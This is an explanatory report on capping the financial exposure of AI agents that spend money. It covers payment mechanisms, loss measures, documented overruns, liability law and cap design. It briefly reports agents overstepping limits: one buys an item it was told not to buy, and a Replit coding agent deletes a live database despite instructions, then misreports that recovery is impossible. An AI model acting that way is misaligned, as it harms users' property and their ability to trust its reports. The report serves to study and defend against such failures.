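# Sizing financial exposure limits for AI agents that can spend money

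## What does it mean to limit an agent's financial exposure?

Here, an AI agent is an AI system that can commit or pay money without a person approving each step. Firms use agents to reorder supplies, book flights, manage online advertising and pay for software, and consumers have begun to shop through them. An agent's exposure is the most that people can lose through it before someone stops it. This includes money already paid and orders the agent has placed that are still unpaid. Limiting exposure means capping that amount and enforcing the cap outside the agent, so that a fault in the agent cannot raise or remove it.

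Clearing houses in financial markets have long dealt with a similar problem. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so it bears the loss when a trading firm defaults. It therefore makes each firm set money aside to cover its own possible default. The comparison with agents is useful but imperfect, because an agent often has only a short record, its operator may swap in a new model version, and thousands of other agents may run on the same model and share its faults.

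### The parties to a purchase

The user is the person or firm whose money the agent spends. The operator runs the agent and offers it to users, often using a model made by another firm, the model provider. A merchant sells the goods, and a payment firm (a card issuer, a card network or a wallet company) moves the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes similar roles and adds that delegation runs in a chain, since an agent may depend on an outside data supplier or on another agent, each with suppliers of its own. Knowing that an account had permission to pay therefore does little to show that the payment was what the user wanted, because any step in the chain may have strayed from it.

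One firm may hold two of these roles. Business customers of Mercury, a financial technology company, build and run their own agents on any AI platform they choose, so each customer is both user and operator. Mercury supplies the card and its controls. According to its customer guide, *Agent cards*, Mercury does not vet or manage the agent.

No single party sees the whole purchase. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the operator has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment firm has a record of the charge, and all three may be accurate. The purchase can go through because the user approved the agent's access to the account weeks earlier and that access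 still permits checkout, while the instruction never leaves the operator's systems. A limit therefore has to be enforced by a party that both knows it and can refuse the payment, which in practice is usually the payment firm.

### How an agent gets spending power

The simplest way to limit an agent's financial exposure is to give it a payment card. A person at the customer firm creates an agent card in Mercury's app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can then fetch the card details through Mercury's API and enter them at a checkout. It cannot create more agent cards, raise its own limit or unfreeze a card that a person has frozen. Mercury says this caps the customer's "maximum exposure" at the combined limits of the agent cards that people have created. That is correct for card charges, but it leaves out anything the agent commits the firm to by other means, such as an order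 on 30-day invoice terms.

A card credential can be much narrower than that. With Link, a wallet run by the payment company Stripe, the agent requests a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves it, and Link returns a credential that works only for that purchase. The request lapses if the customer doesn't respond within 30 minutes, according to Stripe's technical guide, *Enable agents to spend*. If shipping or tax raises the price, the agent has to ask again. A thief who steals a one-time credential can spend at most the approved amount, whereas a thief who steals a reusable card number can spend whatever remains of the limit.

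A second way to limit exposure is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The best-known scheme is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. The AP2 specification pairs a Checkout Mandate, for what the agent buys, with a Payment Mandate, for the payment. According to the specification of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. When the user is present, the mandates refer to a finished shopping basket. When the user is away, the payments firm Eco explains, the user signs both mandates beforehand and includes constraints, such as which merchants the agent may use and which items it may accept. Receipts at the end give either side evidence in a dispute. A mandate holds no money, and the payment still goes through a card network or another existing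 system.

The third route is a wallet that the agent controls, usually one that holds digital currency. One protocol for this is x402, which was started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such systems, describes how an agent asks a server for data and receives a "payment required" code with machine-readable instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request, without a person clicking anything. Fireblocks, a firm that provides custody for digital assets, warns users of its own x402 agent that the agent's code contains no cap per payment or per period. Spending is instead limited by the policy rules that Fireblocks applies from outside and by the wallet's balance, which is a hard ceiling unless somebody sets the wallet to refill automatically.

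### How far agents may spend unattended

In late 2026, whether a person must approve each of an agent's purchases depends on the product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for Pro subscribers in the United States, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the agent to use only after the user has reviewed the items, the total and the card, and approved the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Stripe's Link wallet also required approval for each request at launch, and Stripe's announcement, Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, set out a similar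 plan to relax that rule. Mercury's cards already let agents spend up to a preset limit without a person's approval. Ramp, which provides company cards, lets an agent draw on a fund subject to the fund's spending limit, merchant rules and approval policies, so the customer firm decides how much of the spending still needs a person's approval.

Business products have thus gone further than consumer ones. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Corpay and Sunrate, two business payment firms, alongside Ramp and Mercury among the companies that offer cards to agents. For consumers, Google introduced a Task mode for its Gemini assistant on November 17. Newsroom America says it completes purchases under spending caps. United Airlines, by contrast, has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. JPMorgan Chase blocks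 purchases when a customer has given an agent their credit card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

If the user actually reads and approves every purchase request, the agent can lose at most what the user has agreed to. Mao and colleagues do not count such software as autonomous, and they call trading tools that wait for human confirmation "co-pilot systems". Exposure is harder to limit under what they call delegated autonomy, where an agent carries out a broad range of transactions within set policies and people review the results from time to time. In that case, the exposure limit has to cap losses because users no longer approve each purchase.

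### An example: the purchasing agent

The running example is a small manufacturer that lets a delegated agent buy its parts and supplies. The agent places 20 orders a working day at $250 on average, which comes to $5,000 a day, or about $100,000 in a month of 20 working days. Its largest routine order is $4,000. It can place 10 orders an hour, and the firm takes up to 3 hours to notice a problem and stop the agent.

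These figures give a first estimate of exposure. In 3 hours a faulty agent can place 30 orders. If they are of average size, the firm has committed $7,500. If each is as large as the largest routine order, the total is $120,000, more than the agent normally spends in a month. The total could be higher still unless someone outside the agent refuses larger orders, because a faulty agent may exceed its routine order sizes. The firm might return some of the goods or use them later, so the eventual loss could be well below the exposure. But exposure is the most the firm could commit before the agent stops, so the estimate should not assume that suppliers will accept returns.

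Average spending is a poor guide to exposure, and the price of the agent's services is a worse one. Suppose an operator charges $2 for a task in which its agent compares quotes and renews a supply contract worth $10,000. The $2 covers the operator's computing costs and profit. If the agent renews the wrong contract and the supplier will not cancel, the user may lose $10,000, and refunding the fee would return only $2 of that. For the same fee, the agent could put $50 or $1 million at risk, depending on what it has authority to sign.

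### Budgets, collateral and loss layers

Three tools deal with this risk in different ways. A budget is the money an agent is authorized to spend, per purchase, per period or in total. It caps the loss when a payment firm enforces it. Collateral is assets that someone sets aside in advance and forfeits to cover a loss, so it determines whose money is used first. The collateral a trading firm posts with a clearing house is called initial margin. Loss layers are the fixed order in which other parties pay once the collateral runs out.

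Suppose an agent wastes its entire $10,000 budget. The operator had posted $3,000 of collateral, which goes to the user at once. An insurance policy pays the next $5,000, and the user bears the last $2,000. If the operator had posted $6,000 instead, the insurer would have paid $4,000 and the user would have lost nothing, but the total loss would still have been $10,000. Only a smaller budget would have reduced it. Without any collateral or insurance, the user would have to absorb the whole $10,000 or dispute it afterwards.

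An agent can do the wrong thing without exceeding its budget, and deciding who bears the loss may then take a long argument. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that no rule yet settles whether the user, the model provider, the merchant or somebody else should bear such a loss. Companies face a similar problem. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a firm approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper seller and buys from it instead. The purchase is below the spending limit but still outside what the firm approved.

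A budget limits how much an agent's incorrect purchases can cost. This is a more modest and achievable aim than making every purchase correct.

### Three measures of loss

Exposure describes the worst case, however likely it is. Anyone pricing an agent's risk or deciding how much collateral to hold also needs probabilities. Three measures are standard in finance, and each covers a stated period, here a month.

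Expected loss is the average loss over all outcomes, weighted by probability. Value at risk is the smallest amount that losses have at least a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, which at the 99% level are the worst 1%.

The table applies them to three imaginary agents. Each either loses the stated amount in a month or loses nothing.

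| Agent | Possible loss | Probability | Expected loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 20% | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $10,000 | 2% | $200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $40,000 | 0.5% | $200 | $0 | $20,000 |

Agent B's expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200. Its chance of losing nothing is 98%, which is below 99%, so its 99% value at risk is the next possible loss, $10,000. The worst 1% of months all cost $10,000, so its expected shortfall is also $10,000.

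All three agents have an expected loss of $200, and an insurer covering thousands of independent agents might charge about that much for each, plus costs. A firm with a single agent can't rely on that average. With agent B, it would lose nothing in most months and then perhaps $10,000 in one, and $200 of collateral would cover only 2% of that loss.

Agent C shows a weakness of value at risk. Its 99% value at risk is zero because it loses nothing in 99.5% of months, yet it can lose more than the other two agents combined. Expected shortfall does reflect this risk. Half of the worst 1% of months cost $40,000 and the other half cost nothing, for an average of $20,000, but that is only half of what the firm would need when the fault occurs. The zero is also sensitive to the estimated probability of the fault. If the true probability were 1.1% instead of 0.5%, agent C's 99% value at risk would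 be $40,000, and the firm could not distinguish the two probabilities from a few months without losses.

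## What have spending agents lost so far, and who paid?

Most documented losses from AI agents are bills for running them. Every call an agent makes to its model costs money, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill for days without buying anything. Most reported amounts are small, and whoever was running the agent has usually paid. Stolen money and wrong purchases are documented only in scattered cases.

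### The catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) has the largest collection of incidents, including 63 confirmed cases of agents running up larger bills than their users intended. Khan chose 21 agent-building projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All were popular there in January 2026 and either offered a cost limit or had already drawn a complaint about costs. He searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. In 63 of these, a user reported an actual overrun. Most of the other 47 are requests for a spending cap or admissions by developers that their software had no working one. A second person sorted the entries independently and largely agreed with him.

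The largest loss, about $2,150 by a single user, makes up most of the money lost in the catalogue. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly compressed its own conversation history. At about $59 a day, a user who checked the bill every morning could have stopped that loss at roughly a quarter of the total. Anthropic fixed the fault two days after the report. Both losses were billed to the user's account.

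The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 entries, is the retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays for each attempt. Another 22 entries concern costs that the software failed to show or record properly. In 13, the agent sent the model a longer history with each call, so each call cost more than the last. Twelve concern software with no reliable overall spending cap.

Eleven more arise when an agent divides its work among sub-agents that share a budget. For example, if $10 is left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for an $8 task, and together they spend $16. When Khan reproduced this fault, the sub-agents exceeded their cap in all 30 runs, but they never exceeded it when the program made them take turns. The remaining 25 entries involve stored data, ignored settings and images that inflate the size of a request. These counts are rough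 because the second reviewer agreed only moderately with Khan about which cause applied.

Some developers had relied on limiting the number of steps an agent may take. In Khan's tests, agents with such a limit exceeded a dollar cap more than tenfold, because some steps can cost far more than others.

Khan found no case in which a safeguard stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is to be expected in a collection of complaints, because a user whose cap worked has nothing to report. To check whether his search terms had skewed the results, he also examined 20 of the most popular agent projects without selecting for cost complaints. He found similar reports in 12, so the problem is not confined to a few badly written programs. But he was the only reviewer of the second group and often read only part of the discussion, and the results do not measure how often any one agent overspends.

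### Theft, bad trades and other damage

Besides spending too much, an agent can send money to a thief, make a bad trade, buy the wrong thing, or do damage that involves no payment. A spending limit helps with some of these more than others.

The best-known thefts involve digital currency. In March 2025 an attacker took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from the wallet of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. According to the agent's maintainer, the attacker had broken into its control dashboard and queued instructions to pay. The maintainer then changed the access keys and suspended the dashboard. The project that owned the wallet bore the loss. A cap on each transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have helped, but a more careful model might not have, because the instructions came through the agent's own control system.

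Mao and colleagues point out that such payments are irreversible, so the victim has no card issuer to ask for a refund. They also cite an estimate that agents on one platform had made more than $3 million of deals with each other without escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The estimate comes from the designers of a proposed standard for contracts between agents. It is unaudited, and it measures money at risk rather than losses because it does not include how many of the deals went wrong.

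An agent can lose money on trades that look like normal business. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to employees who asked. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, and the experiment's organisers bore the loss. A purchasing budget would have limited how many cubes the model could buy but would not have stopped it from selling them too cheaply.

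Some of the worst damage doesn't involve a payment. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised a refund. The refund covered what Lemkin had paid for the service but not the time he lost. A limit on card spending would not have prevented this, so a firm that gives an agent access to its systems can lose more than the agent's budget.

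Public loss figures are hardest to find for wrong purchases. Khan's catalogue leaves these purchases out because it covers only the cost of using models. Common examples, such as Wagman's example of a family with flights for the wrong weekend, are hypothetical.

### Authorised, delivered and wrong

Wrong purchases still matter because existing protections cover them poorly. A customer can normally get money back if a thief used the card, the bank made an error or the merchant failed to deliver. None of these applies to Wagman's family, because their own agent made the mistake.

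The payments industry has known about this gap since at least 2025. In October of that year, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) what would happen if a user asked an agent for a weekend in Miami for under $700 and the agent made a mistake. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that an agent might "hallucinate" and buy something nobody had asked for. He said it was unclear who would then have to correct the mistake because the rules were "not fully formed yet".

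The law is clearer about whether the user has a contract with the merchant. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with a merchant's automated system, but it gives no matching right to a customer whose own software made the mistake. That customer therefore depends on the merchant's return policy, or on showing that the payment itself was unauthorised.

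### Is an agent's mistake "unauthorised" under US law?

Who bears the loss depends partly on how the agent paid. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, covers consumers' bank accounts and debit cards. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who initiated it a card, password or other means of access. The official commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

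By this reasoning, a user who gives an agent a debit card and tells it to spend no more than $30 is liable if it spends $300. The user could object that the exception applies to a "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. This objection may fail, because if the agent is only a tool, the user arguably made the transfer, and if the relevant person is the agent's operator, the user gave the operator access.

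The user has a better case if a thief manipulated the agent. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when the thief obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud or robbery. It is an open question whether deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives a merchant reason to think someone else is allowed to use the card, and a private instruction does not necessarily remove it. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot buy fuel with its card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court held the company liable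 because the fuel sellers could reasonably assume he was allowed to use the card.

An agent that enters a card number at a checkout is in much the same position as that pilot. A signed mandate, such as those in Google's AP2, could help the user, because a merchant who can read that the agent may spend at most $30 has little reason to assume that it may spend $300. But the mandate helps only if it includes the limit, and an instruction that stays in the user's chat with the agent would do little to help.

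Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Panellists at a November 2026 banking conference noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Even the broader credit card rules fit poorly when the merchant sent exactly what the agent ordered.

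The table lists the usual limits on what a customer can lose to unauthorised payments. These limits don't apply if the payment counts as authorised.

| Payment | Most the customer normally bears | What makes the payment authorised |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer bank account or debit card | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that; no ceiling on later transfers if the customer leaves them unreported for more than 60 days after the statement | Actual authority, or the customer gave the payer the card or login |
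| US credit card | $50 | Actual, implied or apparent authority |
| EU payment account or card | €50, unless the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent | Consent in the form agreed with the bank |
| UK payment account or card | £35, with the same exceptions | Consent in the form agreed with the bank |

Businesses have less protection. Regulation E does not cover the small manufacturer in the running example, because its account is not for personal or household use. If the firm pays by bank transfer, state commercial law generally makes it responsible for any payment that passed a reasonable security check it had agreed with its bank. An agent using credentials that the firm gave it would normally pass that check. If the agent placed the $120,000 of faulty orders described earlier, the firm would owe its suppliers that sum, minus the price of any goods they agreed to take back.

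### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to refund a payment the customer did not consent to. If the customer denies having authorised the payment, the bank has to prove otherwise, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. The UK has similar rules. Users in Europe may therefore find it easier than users in the United States to challenge a payment that exceeded a signed limit. A payment within the limit would probably count as authorised, even if the agent bought the wrong thing.

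Both systems also allow refunds of some authorised payments. A customer can ask for the money back within eight weeks if the merchant initiated the payment, the customer had not approved an exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This might help with an open-ended subscription that an agent took out, but it is less likely to help when the agent confirmed the exact price at a checkout.

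Consumer law may be more useful than payment law. Consumers in the EU and the UK can generally cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days without giving a reason. Someone whose agent bought an unwanted shirt could send it back, perhaps paying the postage. But the right does not cover passenger transport or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it would not let Wagman's family cancel their holiday.

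UK banks must also reimburse many customers who were tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme is designed for cases where a person was deceived, so it is uncertain how it would apply if the fraudster deceived only the person's agent.

### How contracts allocate the loss

Contracts fill some of these gaps, usually to the user's disadvantage. The major card networks are partly an exception, because they go further than US law and relieve cardholders of all liability for unauthorised purchases. Like the law, however, this promise does not cover purchases the cardholder authorised.

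Banks have been changing their terms to cover agents explicitly. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from November 24 it may treat requests made through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, which the bank may block.

The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treats anything done by a person the customer has given access to as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". The customer is solely responsible unless the law provides otherwise. The new terms treat software almost the same way.

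The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major US banks are making customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) reports that customers are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. Wells Fargo's own summary is more cautious, saying only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. Federal law prevents banks from using their terms to take away consumers' rights under Regulation E, so the terms matter most where the regulation gives no clear protection, which includes many agent mistakes.

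A user might instead try to recover the money from the operator. Operators commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid them. OpenAI's standard US consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if the agent had ruined a $5,000 holiday. Some courts, particularly in Europe, may refuse to enforce such a cap, but few people would sue over a loss of this size.

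### What banks, regulators and consumer advocates want

The largest US banks have mostly responded by keeping outside agents away from customers' money. Four of them let outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, though customers can share read-only data through certain services. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, and it thinks a person should approve any money leaving an account.

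Banks have a real safety concern about agents. Two industry speakers quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer. But banks also have a commercial interest in blocking agents. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Because this would cost banks money, they have a financial stake in their warnings about liability.

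US regulators have not agreed on an approach. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported in June that Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting superintendent of financial services, wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows. Federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. State attorneys general have urged Congress to go in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair to customers (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

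The clearest proposal to shift losses away from users came at the November conference, where an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. This is attractive because the provider can improve the software and the user usually cannot. The rule would be harder to apply when instructions are vague. If a user asks for "a nice hotel near the beach", the user and the provider may reasonably disagree about whether booking one 40 minutes away is an error. The rule would also require a record of the user's request, which the bank does not normally have.

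Consumer advocates have concentrated on the design of payment systems. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, held a public discussion with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab while Google, Stripe and OpenAI were introducing competing standards for agent purchases. According to *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Consumer Reports wanted to make consumer trust and transparency part of those standards from the start. This could matter a good deal in later disputes, since a standard that records the user's limits gives the user evidence to show a bank or a court.

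Courts may have to decide some questions about who pays for agents' losses before legislators do. Financial services lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Until the law is settled, users should plan on bearing the cost of agent errors that involve no fraud.

### Gaps in the record

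The known cases are not enough to estimate how often agents lose money. Khan's 63 overruns come from English-language reports about established projects with public code. They exclude commercial platforms with private code and incidents that firms recorded only internally. The catalogue could also be missing both small and large losses, because someone who loses $5 may not bother to report it and a firm that loses $500,000 may prefer to keep quiet.

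No one knows how many agent runs the cases came from. The 63 overruns would be about one in every 16,000 runs if there were a million runs, or one in 16 million if there were a billion. The number of entries in the wider catalogue rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then, and Khan does not treat the rise as evidence that agents had become more prone to overspend.

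The small losses reported to date are weak evidence about what an agent could lose with a larger budget and nobody approving its purchases. Many consumer products still ask for approval before each purchase, and several large banks do not let outside agents move money at all, so large unattended losses have had few opportunities to occur there. Automated trading has already produced far larger losses, as at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

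## How large should an agent's spending budget be?

When an automated system goes wrong, the loss is roughly its spending rate multiplied by the time people take to stop it. A budget matters most when the system spends quickly. The trading firm Knight Capital showed in 2012 how much a fast system can lose without an automatically enforced limit.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, 212 small customer orders reached a server to which a technician had failed to copy new code. The old code kept sending orders to the market after Knight had already filled the originals. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares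 it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

That is about $10 million a minute, so a stop after five minutes might have kept the loss near $50 million. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

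Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to any automatic control. At the average speed that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit.

The US market access rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), already required something better. A broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders of abnormal size or price and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that a customer who ran the controls would in effect be policing itself.

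The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders. The limits on its trading groups did not count outstanding orders, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mainly listed them and checked that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router failed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

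The rule doesn't say how large a limit should be. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the amount is a business judgment, but the broker should be able to show why it chose that figure and how the figure limits its exposure. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable limits and firms that rely on several separate control systems without considering the total.

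The main requirements of the market access rule would suit an agent that buys machine parts, although the rule does not apply to such an agent. The limit should cover the agent's total spending and automatically block orders that would exceed it, and the agent should not be able to change it.

### What each kind of cap misses

If the small manufacturer's only control is a $4,000 cap per order, a faulty agent can commit $120,000 in the 3 hours before anyone stops it. If the firm also caps spending at $10,000 in any 24 hours, it can lose at most that amount in those 3 hours. This rolling cap is twice the agent's normal daily spending, so it should seldom block ordinary work.

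A cap of $10,000 per calendar day is weaker, because the agent can spend $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after. The reset may also fall within working hours. According to Stripe's *Spending controls*, the daily limits on its cards restart at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in California in winter. A fault that ran from 2:30 to 5:30 p.m. there could cost $20,000.

The table shows what could still go wrong if the manufacturer used each cap alone.

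| Cap | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 per order | A single huge order | 30 orders in 3 hours, for $120,000 |
| $5,000 in any hour | A sudden burst | $15,000 in 3 hours, and more if nobody notices |
| $10,000 in any 24 hours | A fast fault | A lasting fault, which can cost $10,000 every day |
| $120,000 in total until a person renews it | A fault that lasts for weeks | All $120,000 in one afternoon |
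| $5,000 per supplier per day | Heavy spending with one supplier | $5,000 at each of 10 suppliers, for $50,000 |
| 30 orders a day | Endless small orders | 30 orders of $4,000, for $120,000 |
| $10,000 of unpaid commitments | Large invoices and long contracts | Purchases the agent pays for at once |

Even the rolling cap limits the total loss only if someone notices the fault. If the agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it can spend $10,000 three times, or $30,000 in total. A calendar-day cap would allow $40,000, because the fault spans four dates. The firm therefore also needs a total cap, or a rule that freezes the agent once it reaches the daily cap.

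Spending caps do little to prevent small, repeated overcharges. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models use real digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers. When sellers demanded a second payment for data the models had already bought, the models paid in 52 of 108 cases. In one example the extra charge was a tenth of a cent, which is far below any sensible cap per purchase, but a check of earlier receipts would have caught it.

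A cap on the number of payments can also help, and some card programs offer one. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, for example, let cardholders limit both the number of transactions and the amount spent. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where capping the number of payments works better than capping the amount. A firm approves payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and lets its agent redirect any one of them to an approved alternative recipient. A cap on the amount redirected must be at least 12 to cover the largest payment. But a hijacked agent could then redirect all three small payments and still send the large one to a recipient the firm no longer wanted to pay, misdirecting all 24 units. With a cap of one redirected payment, it could misdirect at most 16. The advantage was smaller in tests on larger sets of payments, where the count cap reduced the worst loss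 by about 3% to 17%.

An agent can also exceed its cap if it spends faster than the spending total updates. Stripe says its totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. This hardly matters at 10 orders an hour, but an agent that placed one $4,000 order a second could commit $120,000 before the total caught up.

### Counting commitments and sharing one cap

A commitment should count against the cap when the agent signs it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders $8,000 of steel on a 30-day invoice and then spends $10,000 by card. A $10,000 cap that counts only payments would allow both, for a total of $18,000. If the cap also counted the invoice, the agent would have only $2,000 left to spend after ordering the steel. A 12-month contract at $1,000 a month should count as $12,000 on the first day, so it would exceed the cap and go to a person.

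When the SEC was writing its rule, some brokers asked to count only completed trades, since many orders never go through. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, required brokers to count each order when they enter it, because exposure can build up too quickly to wait for trades to complete. It let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to go through, provided they kept checking the accuracy of the models behind the discount. The manufacturer could do the same for orders that suppliers often decline, once it had the records to justify the discount.

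If an agent can create sub-agents and each gets its own $10,000 cap, five of them can spend $50,000. The SEC's release gives a similar example of a customer who has a $1 million limit and trades on five exchanges. The broker may give each exchange a fixed limit of $200,000, but it can't raise one exchange's limit just because another hasn't used all of its own. Fixed shares keep total spending within the overall limit, but one sub-agent may run out of money while others have plenty left over.

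The alternative is one shared balance from which every agent must reserve money before it spends. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' payments, processes simultaneous requests one at a time so that two sub-agents can't spend the same money, which happened in Khan's tests. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, instead subtracts each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative allowance. The developers fixed this in the next version.

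Reservations can tie up a lot of money when the final price is uncertain. Khan found that a cautious method of reserving money for calls to AI models set aside four to six times what the calls eventually cost. A purchasing agent usually knows the price before it orders, so it can reserve close to the exact amount.

### Finding the best cap

A larger cap lets the agent do more useful work, but it also increases the damage from a fault. Let x be the cap and B(x) the monthly benefit of an agent with that cap. Let p be the expected number of serious faults a month, and L the loss a fault would cause if there were no cap. With the cap, the loss is the smaller of L and x, written min(L, x), and E[min(L, x)] is its average. Finally, k is the monthly cost of keeping a dollar available to cover losses. The best cap maximises:

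B(x) − p E[min(L, x)] − kx

Raising the cap by a dollar adds a dollar to the loss only when a fault would have cost more than the cap. The average loss per fault therefore rises by P(L > x), the probability that L exceeds x. At the best cap, the benefit of one more dollar equals its cost:

B′(x) = p P(L > x) + k

Here B′(x) is the extra benefit from a slightly higher cap. In words, the user should keep raising the cap until the benefit from the next dollar no longer exceeds what that dollar adds to expected losses and the cost of capital.

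Suppose the manufacturer expects a serious fault in 2% of months, and keeping a dollar available costs it 1 cent a month. A higher cap saves staff time because fewer orders need approval, but each extra dollar saves less as the cap rises. In this invented example, an extra dollar saves $200 divided by the cap.

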